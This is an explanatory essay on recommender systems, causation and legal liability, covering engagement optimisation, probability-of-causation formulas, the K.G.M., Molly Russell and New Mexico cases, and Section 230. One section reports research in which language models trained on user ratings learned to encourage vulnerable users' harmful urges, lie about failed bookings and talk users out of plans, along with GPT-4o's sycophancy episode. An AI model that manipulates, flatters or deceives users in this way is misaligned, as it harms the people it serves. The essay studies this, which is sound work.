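Recommenders have moved towards optimising long-run engagement and retention, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), which describes a method used at Pinterest. Retention is hard to optimise directly because return visits are infrequent and come too late to credit to particular recommendations. Pinterest's method therefore rewards behaviour within a session that predicts a later return. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a podcast recommender, used for hundreds of millions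 of listeners, that relies on early signs of lasting listening habits.

The measured gains vary greatly. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform, in which a system that planned ahead within a session produced 15.81% more watches of at least ten seconds than one that considered only the next step. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that a method that valued lasting relationships between viewers and creators raised weekly retention by 0.021% on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou.

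These figures show that long-run objectives are in use and that they raise engagement. They don't show whether the system chose better videos or made its users easier to please. A company could test this by giving both groups of users the same ranking afterwards and checking whether their choices still differed. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

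Users may also resist the system's influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows in a mathematical model that people who notice the influence can limit it by consuming less. This is little help to people who don't notice it.

### Language models trained on users' approval

The clearest demonstrations come from language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs, and only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging those urges. The model learned to recognise these users from context and encourage them, while giving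 the others appropriate advice.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change. They missed what happened to a small group, as averages do in some audits of recommenders.

Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings and backfired in others. When a booking tool failed, the model trained on unfiltered data learned to lie that it had made the booking. Filtering stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

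In the therapy exchanges, the model exploited a weakness that users already had. It had no incentive to change them, because each exchange lasted a single turn and the model gained nothing from their later opinions. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they tried it and enjoyed it. There the model did learn to steer them, by leaving out the risks, although Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. A short-sighted objective therefore protects against a system changing its users, but not against it exploiting weaknesses they already have. For example, a recommender with no incentive to make a girl ill can still gain from showing dieting videos to a girl who is already ill.

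A milder version of the problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to the problem along with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Tests on a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

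OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. That may well reduce flattery, which people can come to dislike. But it also lengthens the period over which a system could gain by changing what satisfies people, so the new measure needs the same test as the old one.

An attempt to manipulate can also fail. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with people in the US, the UK and India that separately measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and whether participants' beliefs or behaviour changed.

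### What an incentive adds to a claim of causation

Suppose the man's lawyers find that the platform trained its recommender on 90-day watch time, and that internal simulations showed that it gained when users became absorbed in a single subject. This makes the harm easier to foresee. The precaution to test is then the same recommender with a shorter horizon or a penalty for unwanted shifts. The company could replay his home page under that alternative and count how many of the 100 videos disappear.

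It still doesn't show that anyone was steered. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the lawyers have shown that the incentive was present, and perhaps that training would reveal it. To show that the system pursued the incentive, they would need the logs. They would also need other evidence that the man changed as a result.

A recommendation system can cause harm without gaining from it, so the lack of an incentive is not a defence. The field experiments described earlier found some effects on attitudes but did not test whether the ranking gained from them. The harm to the victim is also just as great when the company gains nothing. However, the lack of an incentive does remove one explanation of why the system would keep producing the harm.

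### Intent or objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that a court should not ask what the system intended, though talk of incentives and manipulation suggests that question. Their reason is that present AI programs don't have intentions as humans do. If liability depended on intent, a company could escape it by using a program where it would otherwise have used a person.

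Ayres and Balkin propose two methods that the law already uses. The law can ascribe an intention to a program by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it can apply an objective standard, such as reasonable care, regardless of what anyone intended. In both cases the people and companies behind the program are responsible. Ayres and Balkin compare a badly designed model to a defective product, for which courts weigh the risks of a design against its usefulness. They add that the law sometimes requires proof of a person's actual state of mind to avoid frightening people out of lawful speech, a reason that doesn't apply to programs because they can't be frightened.

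For a recommender, this means asking whether a careful company would have trained the system on 90-day watch time without testing for such effects on users, rather than whether the system meant to absorb the man.

Gervais and Nay (2026) object in *The Phantom Agent* that this view rests on "metaphysical denial", the idea that a thing without a mind can't have intentions. Courts infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds either. Gervais and Nay therefore propose that courts weigh several factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, with humans still bearing the liability. They also ran an experiment on whether AI agents keep pursuing a goal after repeated failures. The law firm Jones Walker explains that they treat the question of intent as separate from whether an AI system is a legal person.

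The two sides disagree less than the label implies, since Ayres and Balkin also allow courts to ascribe intent. But their presumption covers every foreseeable consequence, so it treats a side effect the same as a profitable strategy of steering users. The difference matters where the law punishes intentional wrongs more heavily. The objective standard is easier to apply when deciding whether a company must compensate someone, because a court can examine design documents, replays and the tests that the company ran or skipped. Evidence of a machine's intention is much less reliable. When Williams and colleagues had their models write out their reasoning, the text nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, and such text may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

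## Moving from average effects to one person's harm

Suppose a sound experiment shows that videos about the imaginary plot raise the rate of serious assault among people who watch them. The shopkeeper's lawyers still have to show that this man would not have attacked anyway. Epidemiologists have a formula that turns an average effect into a probability for one person, and courts often use it.

### From relative risk to the probability of causation

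The formula starts from the relative risk (RR), which is the risk of a harm with the exposure divided by the risk without it. In an invented example, a million people watch the videos and together commit an average of 7.96 serious assaults a year. Without the videos they would commit 4.96, so the relative risk is 7.96/4.96, or about 1.6.

Three of the 7.96 assaults would not have happened without the videos. If all we know about a man is that he watched them and committed one of the assaults, the chance that the videos made the difference is 3/7.96, or about 38%. This is the probability of causation (PC):

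PC = (risk with exposure − risk without it) / risk with exposure

Dividing the top and bottom by the risk without exposure gives the usual form:

PC = (RR − 1)/RR

A relative risk of 1.2 gives a 17% probability of causation, 2 gives 50%, and 4 gives 75%. In a civil case the claimant has to show that causation is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%, so lawyers often treat a relative risk above 2 as the test. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a US federal appeals court used this reasoning to rule against families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects. Their experts had not shown that the drug more than doubled the risk. The court added that a smaller relative risk could still be enough when combined with other evidence about the claimant.

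Without that addition, the threshold gives odd results. If a ranking raised serious assaults by exposed users by a fifth, it would account for one in six of those assaults, yet no victim could win a case using the average effect alone. At a relative risk of 2.1, every victim could win, including the 48% whose attackers would have attacked anyway.

The relative risk also has to match the claim. In a negligence case, the risk "without exposure" should be the risk under a careful design. The natural experiments described earlier didn't measure that risk.

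### What the formula assumes

The formula is right only if the comparison group shows what would have happened to the exposed people without the exposure. Epidemiologists call a failure of this condition confounding. Suppose researchers had compared the million viewers with a million calmer people who together commit four assaults a year. The relative risk would seem to be about 2 and the probability of causation about 50%, even though the videos' effect would be unchanged.

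The other assumption is that the exposure never prevents the harm. Suppose the videos provoked five assaults but kept two other men at home who would otherwise have attacked someone. The total would still rise by three, from 4.96 to 7.96. The videos would have caused five of the 7.96 assaults, or 63%, but the formula would still give 38%.

Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out what remains when nobody can rule out prevention. In *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) they showed that, without confounding, the formula gives a lower bound:

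PC ≥ (RR − 1)/RR, or zero if that is negative

For a rare harm, the same data are consistent with a probability of causation as high as 100%. So a relative risk above 2 supports the claimant, but a relative risk of 1.6 doesn't show that the exposure probably wasn't the cause. Courts that require a relative risk of at least 2 are treating the formula's lower limit as the exact probability.

Tian and Pearl also derived a bound that allows for confounding, by combining an experiment with records of what people chose for themselves:

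PC ≥ (share of everyone harmed − share who would suffer the harm if nobody were exposed) / share both exposed and harmed

In their example, 1,000 people choose to take a drug and 2 of them die, while 28 die among 1,000 who don't take it. A separate experiment shows that 1.4% of such people would die if nobody took the drug, which is 28 out of 2,000. The 28 people who died without taking it account for all of those deaths, so the drug must have killed both takers who died, a probability of (30 − 28)/2 = 1. The experiment alone would have made a much weaker case. The drug raised the death rate only from 1.4% to 1.6%, so the formula gives (1.6 − 1.4)/1.6 = 12.5%. The example ignores sampling error, which would hide a difference of two deaths in real data. A platform with millions of users has both kinds of data, since it runs experiments and logs what people choose.

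The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised a more basic objection in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988). The formula counts extra cases, but an exposure can also cause a case by bringing it forward. Suppose a girl develops an eating disorder at 14 because of her feed, but would otherwise have developed it at 17. A study that counts cases by age 18 finds no difference, so the formula gives zero, although she lost three years of health. Greenland and Robins argue that researchers can't tell from how often a disease occurs how many cases the exposure contributed to, unless they also assume something about how the disease develops. In 2000 they applied the point to lawsuits and compensation schemes, which they thought could badly understate the probability of causation.

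Their objection matters a great deal for depression and eating disorders, which come and go and vary in severity. It matters less for a single assault, although making an assault happen ten years sooner is also a harm.

### Two groups behind one average

Even when both assumptions hold, the 38% may not apply to any individual viewer. Suppose that 990,000 of the million viewers have a 4 in a million chance of committing a serious assault each year, whatever they watch. The other 10,000 already hate immigrants and have begun to think about violence. Their yearly chance is 100 in a million without the videos and 400 in a million with them.

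| Group | People | Assaults without the videos | Assaults with the videos | Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most viewers | 990,000 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1 | 0% |
| Receptive viewers | 10,000 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4 | 75% |
| All viewers | 1,000,000 | 4.96 | 7.96 | 1.6 | 38% |

The split follows the pattern in the study of VK, where the network increased hate crime only in cities where nationalists already had strong support. The videos made no difference for an attacker from the large group, but they probably did for one from the small group. The average falls between these two cases because about half the attackers (4 out of 7.96) come from each group.

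The lawyers therefore need evidence about which group the man was in, but they don't need certainty. The probability of causation is 75% inside the small group and zero outside it, so the probability in his case is above 50% if the chance that he belonged to the small group is more than two thirds.

Suppose 60% of the attackers from the small group had sent threatening messages before they saw any of the videos, compared with 20% of the other attackers. If the man had sent such messages, the odds that he belonged to the small group rise from about 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%, and the probability of causation becomes 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. If a thorough search finds no such messages, the probability of causation falls to about 25%. One kind of record can therefore determine which side of the legal line a case falls on, even when the research on averages stays the same.

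| Record | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, posts and searches from before the exposure | Whether he already hated immigrants or talked of violence | People delete messages, and many never write such things down |
| Police and medical files | Earlier violence, addiction or mental illness | They cover only what came to official notice |
| The platform's logs | What he watched, for how long, and whether he came from the home page, a search or a link | Autoplay can run in an empty room, and he may have had other accounts |
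| Dated messages from during and after the exposure | Whether his language and plans changed, and when | He may have picked up the same ideas from friends |
| Testimony from people who knew him | Changes that left no written trace | After an attack, everyone looks for signs |

The records used to place him in a group have to date from before he saw the videos. If the videos made him hateful, a hateful message he wrote the following month is partly their effect, and treating it as evidence that he was already hateful would wrongly count in the company's favor.

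The 75% is also a guess unless someone has measured the risks in groups like his. The group has to make sense apart from the case, because a lawyer who can choose its boundaries afterwards can nearly always find a group that gives the number they need. No study has yet measured such risks for a recommender, so the example shows how to reason about a case like the man's but doesn't give a figure for it.

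### The K.G.M. trial

Juries have no formula for deciding whether a recommendation system harmed a particular person. The best-known example is the case of K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian who sued over depression, anxiety and body-image problems. She began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, 10 or 11, depending on the report. In November 2025 the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to end the case before trial. According to Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), K.G.M. had evidence that Instagram's features drew her into compulsive viewing and were a substantial factor in her harm, but Meta could argue that the content was to blame.

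California's usual test of factual causation is whether conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. Under the state's model jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), conduct meets the test if a reasonable person would say it contributed to the harm. It must be more than a "remote or trivial" factor, but it needn't be the only cause. An optional last sentence adds the but-for test, under which conduct doesn't count if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges leave that sentence out when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm by itself.

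The test separates the size of the contribution from the probability that there was one. The contribution can be small, but the standard of proof is no lower than usual. The claimant must show that a contribution was more likely than not, and if the probabilities are evenly balanced, the judge must find for the defendant. A 60% chance that Instagram made a modest contribution would therefore be enough, but a 30% chance that it was the main cause would not.

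In a 2021 medical case, the highest court in Massachusetts called the "substantial factor" test unnecessarily confusing and dropped it. Jurors there now use the but-for test in most cases, including those with several alleged causes. MCLE's *Doull v. Foster* (2021), a set of training materials for lawyers, reproduces the decision.

In Los Angeles, Meta pointed to K.G.M.'s turbulent home life as another explanation and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that her medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home. YouTube's lawyers argued that the platform resembles television more than social media, and that she had used it less as she grew older. According to YouTube's data, she watched Shorts, its feed of short vertical videos, for an average of about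 one minute a day.

The apps could still have contributed. Abuse at home and compulsive use of Instagram could both have been necessary for her illness to become as bad as it did, and a girl who is already unhappy may be more easily harmed. The therapists' records are weak evidence either way, since they partly reflect what the therapists thought to ask. YouTube's figure is more relevant because it concerns her actual exposure. But Shorts began in 2020, when she was about 14, so the figure leaves out most of the childhood during which she says the habit formed.

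K.G.M.'s evidence also had gaps. Internal documents showed that Meta's executives wanted to attract children and keep them on its apps, but not what happened to her. The jury had to rely mainly on her account and the opinions of expert witnesses for that. She testified that she ran to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had received, compared herself constantly with others and withdrew from her family. Her testimony is direct evidence of how the features affected her, but she had a large stake in the outcome.

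*Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. Because of Section 230, the judge had told them to ignore the content of the posts and videos. Two of the seven questions on the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta concern causation. One is whether the company's negligence in designing or operating Instagram was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M., and the other is whether its failure to warn was. On 25 March 2026 the jury answered yes to all seven questions, and it reached the same conclusions about YouTube. *Jury decides YouTube, Meta should pay $6 million in damages* (Schulze and Leib, 2026) reports that the jurors split ten to two on every answer. California requires only nine of the twelve jurors to agree in a civil case.

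The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Meta's share of the total is therefore $4.2 million and YouTube's is $1.8 million.

The 70% is Meta's share of responsibility relative to YouTube's, so it does not mean that Instagram caused 70% of her illness. The *Verdict Form* on damages lists only Meta and YouTube and requires their percentages to add up to 100. The jurors therefore could not use it to compare either company's contribution with that of her home life, or of Snapchat and TikTok, which had settled before the trial.

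The verdict also doesn't separate the recommender's effect from that of other features. K.G.M.'s lawyers attacked infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, beauty filters and the display of likes, and the question on the form covers the "design or operation" of each service as a whole. A juror could have answered yes because of beauty filters alone. Jurors give no reasons, so nobody can tell which feature persuaded them.

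The jurors also did not have to find that K.G.M. would have been healthy without the apps. She claimed that social media had made her existing problems worse, so the question was whether she would have been less ill without it. A study that only counts who is depressed and who isn't would miss that difference, which is one reason a jury can reasonably find causation where the relative risk is below 2. Because the verdict concerned the worsening of one person's existing problems, it is also poor evidence about teenagers in general.

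Meta and Google asked Judge Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, and she refused in early June. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and YouTube said it would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Thousands of similar claims are pending, but later test cases have added little. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims. CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026) reports that the second Los Angeles trial then ended without a verdict, after Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled in November.

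### The Molly Russell inquest

An English coroner had faced a similar question in September 2022. Molly Russell died in November 2017, aged 14. In the last six months of her life she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 items on Instagram. About 2,100 of them concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found it likely that the material "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way".

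This is close to the Californian test. "More than minimal" and "more than remote or trivial" describe contributions of about the same size, and both tests require that the contribution be more likely than not. But an inquest serves a different purpose. It establishes who died and how, and the law forbids a coroner to frame the conclusion as a finding of civil liability. Walker did not have to decide what a careful company would have done or how much of the material Molly would still have seen if Instagram had done it.

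It would also be a mistake to count the two decisions as findings of the same kind. The Los Angeles jurors had to set the content aside and judge the design, while Walker's conclusion is about the content.

The inquest is the more informative of the two about recommenders. Walker found that the platforms' algorithms had at times led to binges of images, videos and text, some of which Molly had not asked for. This finding is about one girl's exposure, and records from her own accounts support it. It does not establish how much of the rest she would have found by searching. About 87% of what she engaged with on Instagram had nothing to do with these subjects.

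### Claims about a whole population

Governments can act without proving what happened to any one person. New Mexico sued Meta over harm to children in general. In March 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations of a consumer protection law and set a penalty of $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a separate trial on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public. In August he ruled that it had, and ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund for treatment and prevention.

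The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) relies partly on Zachary Ward, an expert in health and decision science who analysed a 2023 state survey of students. He estimated what share of the young people with each problem would not have had it "but for" social media:

| Problem | Share due to social media |
|---|---|
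| At least one mental health concern, ages 11–17 | 21% |
| Symptoms of depression | 26% |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 20% |
| Less than eight hours' sleep | 15% |
| At least one risk factor for suicide | 22% |
| Disordered eating, middle school only | 40% |

Every figure is below 50%, so a court that required a relative risk above 2 would probably have rejected a claim from an individual teenager whose only evidence was these averages. The shares include affected children with little or no exposure, so the probability for an exposed child is somewhat higher. If four fifths of the depressed children were exposed, 26% becomes 26/80, or about 33%. The figures were enough for the state, because a fifth of a large problem is still large and it didn't matter which children made up that fifth.

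The estimates come from survey data, so Ward could adjust only for other influences that the survey recorded. Unhappy teenagers may also turn to social media because they are unhappy. Meta's experts testified that the research doesn't definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. The judge found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh the evidence as a whole. He also wrote that, leaving the percentages aside, Meta's engagement practices would very probably increase anxiety, depression and lost sleep, so the ruling doesn't depend entirely on Ward's estimates.

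Ward's figures also describe social media as a whole, and Meta's apps are not what teenagers use most. In a 2024 survey cited in the judgment, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily, 57% TikTok and 50% Instagram. The judge held that other companies' contributions were no defence if Meta's own was substantial. He drew on testimony from school staff who named Instagram as their largest source of trouble. That testimony is relevant to Meta's contribution but much less precise than a percentage.

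The order limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month but does not restrict recommendation algorithms, although the judgment describes them as a core part of the design. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that Biedscheid left recommendations, autoplay and infinite scroll in place because restricting only Meta's would put it at a disadvantage to its competitors. Meta has said it will appeal. Calvert (2026) argues in *Lessons from New Mexico* that states should not use nuisance law to get judges to redesign services that carry speech. A separate $25 billion New Mexico judgment in October concerned privacy and content moderation on Facebook and has no bearing on harm to children's health.

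The largest sum so far in a case about harm to young people came from a settlement. Meta's trial against four states began in federal court in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later, when Meta settled with nearly every state. The California Attorney General's office, in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), put the payment at up to $17 billion over ten years, subject to court approval. Under the proposed terms, users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., both of which only a parent could lift. They would no longer see like counts and could choose a non-personalised feed. About 30% of the money depends on whether YouTube and TikTok adopt similar measures and pay a matching amount, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*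 (Ortutay and Chan, 2026).

The settlement, however large, doesn't prove that the apps caused harm, and it isn't evidence that they are harmless. The trial stopped before the jury could decide anything, and a court that approves a settlement doesn't rule on whether the allegations were true. The amount mostly reflects what each side feared. Meta had said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought this unlikely, but even a 1.3% chance of such a penalty has an expected cost of about $18 billion, so a company convinced of its innocence might still have paid. The states' claims also included deceiving the public and collecting young children's data, which a company can do without making anyone ill.

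However, the terms could produce better evidence than the trial would have. If the default limits end when a user turns 18, researchers could compare people just below and just above that age, who should otherwise be similar. An independent auditor will also assess how well the measures work.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" from their design and algorithms at least once a year, even if no harm has occurred. These include risks to children, public health, elections and people's physical and mental well-being. The companies must then take reasonable measures against the risks they find, such as changing or testing their recommenders, and pay for an independent audit. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user,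 and give approved researchers access to data.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for failing in these duties, without identifying anyone who was injured. It needs evidence that a risk was foreseeable and that the company's response was inadequate. An experiment showing a small average effect could be enough, even with a relative risk well below 2. Users can also seek compensation under the Act for losses caused by a breach, but they have to prove causation in the ordinary way.

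## Separating the design from the content it delivers

The jurors in K.G.M.'s case had to judge Instagram's design and ignore its posts because US law treats the two differently. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Companies remain liable for what they build themselves. So a claimant has to show that the claim is about the design, even though a feed has no effect without posts.

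In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc*, one of the lawsuits over the Buffalo shooting, the appeal judge Lindley (2025) traces online services' protection from liability for users' posts to a 1995 case. A New York court had held the online service Prodigy liable for its users' defamatory posts because it screened some posts and so counted as a publisher. That gave services a reason not to screen anything, and Congress reversed the result. The protection doesn't cover material that the company helped to create or develop. Most of the litigation over recommenders is about whether choosing a post for someone is publishing it or something more.

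### Ranking as publishing

In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court considered a claim that Facebook's algorithms had spread content linked to Hamas. The court held that Facebook was still a publisher when its software matched posts to users' interests, even if the users hadn't looked for those posts. It reasoned that publishers have always decided what to print and where, and that if arranging material counted as creating it, Section 230 would not protect any service that arranged its users' posts.

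*M.P. v. Meta* (2025) is closer to the shopkeeper's case. A white supremacist murdered nine Black people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, and the child of one victim argued that Facebook's pursuit of engagement had radicalised the killer. Another federal appeals court compared the ranking to newspaper editors choosing stories for the front page, and upheld the dismissal of the case. It did so because the plaintiff blamed Facebook for publishing, not because it found that the ranking had no effect on the killer. Calling the feed a defective product doesn't help, because courts look at what the plaintiff blames the company for.

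Chief Judge Katzmann, dissenting in part in *Force*, argued that Facebook was "proactively creating networks of people" by suggesting friends, groups and events, and that this went beyond publishing what any of those people wrote. His distinction fits the findings on VK, and lawyers with records of such suggestions should base a separate claim on them. The Buffalo families had not made such a claim, and Lindley gave that as a reason for not following Katzmann.

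Two Rohingya women say that Facebook's algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages. Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports that they have asked a full federal appeals court to rehear their case, and that Meta sees no need for the court to revisit its reading of Section 230.

### Recommending as the company's own speech

A third federal appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok had put a "Blackout Challenge" video on the "For You" page of a child, Nylah Anderson, who died attempting the challenge. The judges relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided earlier that summer, in which the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts. They reasoned that if the compilation is TikTok's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also TikTok's own speech under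 Section 230. The statute covers only information from someone else, so it didn't protect the recommendation. According to MLRC's *Third Circuit Cites First Amendment to Limit § 230 Protection* (2024), the ruling concerns recommendations that a platform makes unprompted. The result might have been different if the girl had searched for the video.

The law professor Goldman attacked the decision in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*. Even McBrien (2024), who supported the outcome, doubted the judges' reasoning (*In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*). The weak point is the step from the First Amendment to Section 230. An editor who chooses which readers' letters to print expresses a judgment, but the readers still wrote the letters. Lindley adds that if ranking turned posts into the platform's own speech, the company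 would be liable for every defamatory post it ranked, which is what Congress wanted to prevent.

The two dissenting judges in *Patterson* argued that a feed differs from a newspaper because everyone who buys the paper gets the same front page. A recommender shows puppies to one person and white nationalist content to another, and neither knows what the other sees. This difference is real, but it is less clear why personalizing a feed should make a platform the author of the content rather than its publisher.

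Lindley saw a further obstacle for claimants, because Section 230 protects the company if the ranking is publishing, and the First Amendment protects it if the ranking is the company's own speech. He called this "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose". The dissenters objected that constitutional protection for speech doesn't rule out every injury claim that involves speech. For example, a patient can sue a doctor who leaves out the risks when explaining an operation, even though the explanation is speech.

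A brief described in the Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) takes a middle position. It would protect companies from liability for amplifying speech, but not for design decisions that cause harm or for a recommender's contribution to something illegal beyond amplification. Courts would still have to decide whether building a feed around watch time is a design decision or just a way of amplifying speech.

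Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) argues against any exception for recommendations. It argues that a recommendation is an opinion, so the lawsuits would fail under the First Amendment anyway, but only after legal costs that small services can't afford. On this view, Section 230 is valuable mainly because it lets judges dismiss such cases early. That benefit shrank in August 2026. Masnick and Beadon report with dismay in *Section 230* that a federal appeals court held that the statute gives companies a defence against liability but no right to avoid being sued. The ruling allowed the states' trial against Meta to begin, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta’s Attempt* (2026).

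### Features that do harm whatever people post

A claim is most likely to avoid Section 230 if it targets a feature that would be dangerous with any content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the claimants alleged that a Snapchat filter displaying the user's speed encouraged reckless driving. Section 230 didn't apply because Snap had made the filter and the danger didn't depend on the content of anyone's messages. The court added that the statute would have barred a claim against Snap for showing users their friends' videos of speeding, even if those videos had encouraged the same driving.

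A single lawsuit can include claims about both a platform's design and the content it delivers. In a brief supporting the Buffalo families, the New York State Attorney General (2026) cites a 2025 case about child sexual abuse material on Twitter. The court rejected claims that the company was responsible for the material itself but allowed one about its tool for reporting such material.

Courts have since applied the reasoning in *Lemmon* to social media feeds. Nevada's highest court did so for TikTok in 2025, and Massachusetts's highest court did so for Instagram in 2026. The Massachusetts case concerned infinite scroll, autoplay and disappearing posts. Meta objected that these features are publishing tools because they control how and for how long people see posts. The court accepted that the features do this, but held that the state was instead complaining that the features themselves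 lead to compulsive use.

Applying *Lemmon* to infinite scroll extends it well beyond its facts. The speed filter could cause harm without anyone else's posts, but infinite scroll is harmless on an empty feed. The best reply is that infinite scroll needs some content to cause harm, but not any particular content. A girl who stays up until three because one video follows another loses the same sleep whether the videos are about cooking or dieting. This reply is strong for lost sleep but weaker for an eating disorder, where it matters a great deal which videos she saw.

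### The cooking-tutorial test

Lindley, writing for three of the five judges in *Patterson*, proposed a test for distinguishing the two kinds of claim. He wrote that the families could not plausibly allege that the shooter would have murdered Black people if he had been addicted to "cooking tutorials or cat videos". Their case therefore depended on racist content that other people had posted, and Section 230 barred it. He added that a claim about addiction alone would fail on causation.

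The dissenters thought the majority had misread the claim. The families had also objected to notifications sent through the night, autoplay, endless feeds and weak parental controls. The companies could have changed all of these without removing or demoting any posts. According to the families, compulsive use had isolated the shooter and made him easier to radicalise. On their account, both the racist posts and the design that made him receptive to them were necessary for the murders.

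The New York State Attorney General argued that the test confuses the duty a company allegedly broke, which determines whether Section 230 applies, with the cause of the harm. A claim can concern a duty to design a safe product even if nobody would have been hurt without other people's posts. The Massachusetts court had likewise refused to treat a claim as barred merely because the harm would not have happened without those posts.

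In November 2026, New York's highest court dismissed the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit because of the Buffalo shooter's own intervening act, without relying on Section 230 (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). The decision did not settle the argument over whether a platform's design can be separated from the content it delivers.

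The cooking-tutorial question keeps the design and changes the content, so it can show that the content was necessary for the harm. To find out whether the design was also necessary, we have to keep the content and change the design.

### Why shares don't add up

Suppose researchers could observe four versions of a platform and count the serious violent acts that users commit in a year. These figures are invented:

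| Version of the platform | Acts per million users |
|---|---|
| Neither engagement ranking nor extremist content | 1 |
| Engagement ranking alone | 1 |
| Extremist content alone | 2 |
| Both | 6 |

The second row shows the cooking-tutorial platform, which has the ranking but no extremist content. There are no more acts there than on a platform with neither, so Lindley's intuition is correct for this platform. But where extremist content is present, adding the ranking raises the number of acts from 2 to 6.

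The harm due to the design and the harm due to the content can add up to more than the total, because some acts need both. Starting from the platform with both, removing the ranking prevents 6 − 2 = 4 acts, and removing the content prevents 6 − 1 = 5. These add up to nine, but the platform has only five more acts than it would have with neither, because the four acts that needed both are counted twice. The company can therefore correctly say that removing the content would have prevented all five extra acts, and the claimant can correctly say that removing the ranking would have prevented four of them.

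The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a standard way to force the shares to add up. It introduces the causes one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one adds:

| Order | Acts added by ranking | Acts added by content |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking first | 1 − 1 = 0 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Content first | 6 − 2 = 4 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Average | 2 | 3 |

The ranking is assigned two of the five extra acts and the content three. If a court had already decided that the platform and the people who made the videos must both pay damages, it could use this split to charge the platform 40% and the video makers 60% without collecting more than the total damages.

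The split doesn't show whether the ranking caused a particular assault. Of the six acts on the platform with both, four would not have happened without the ranking. Provided the ranking never prevents an act, the probability that any one of the six depended on it is 4/6, or 67%, which is enough in a civil case. A judge who mistook the 40% for that probability would wrongly dismiss the claim.

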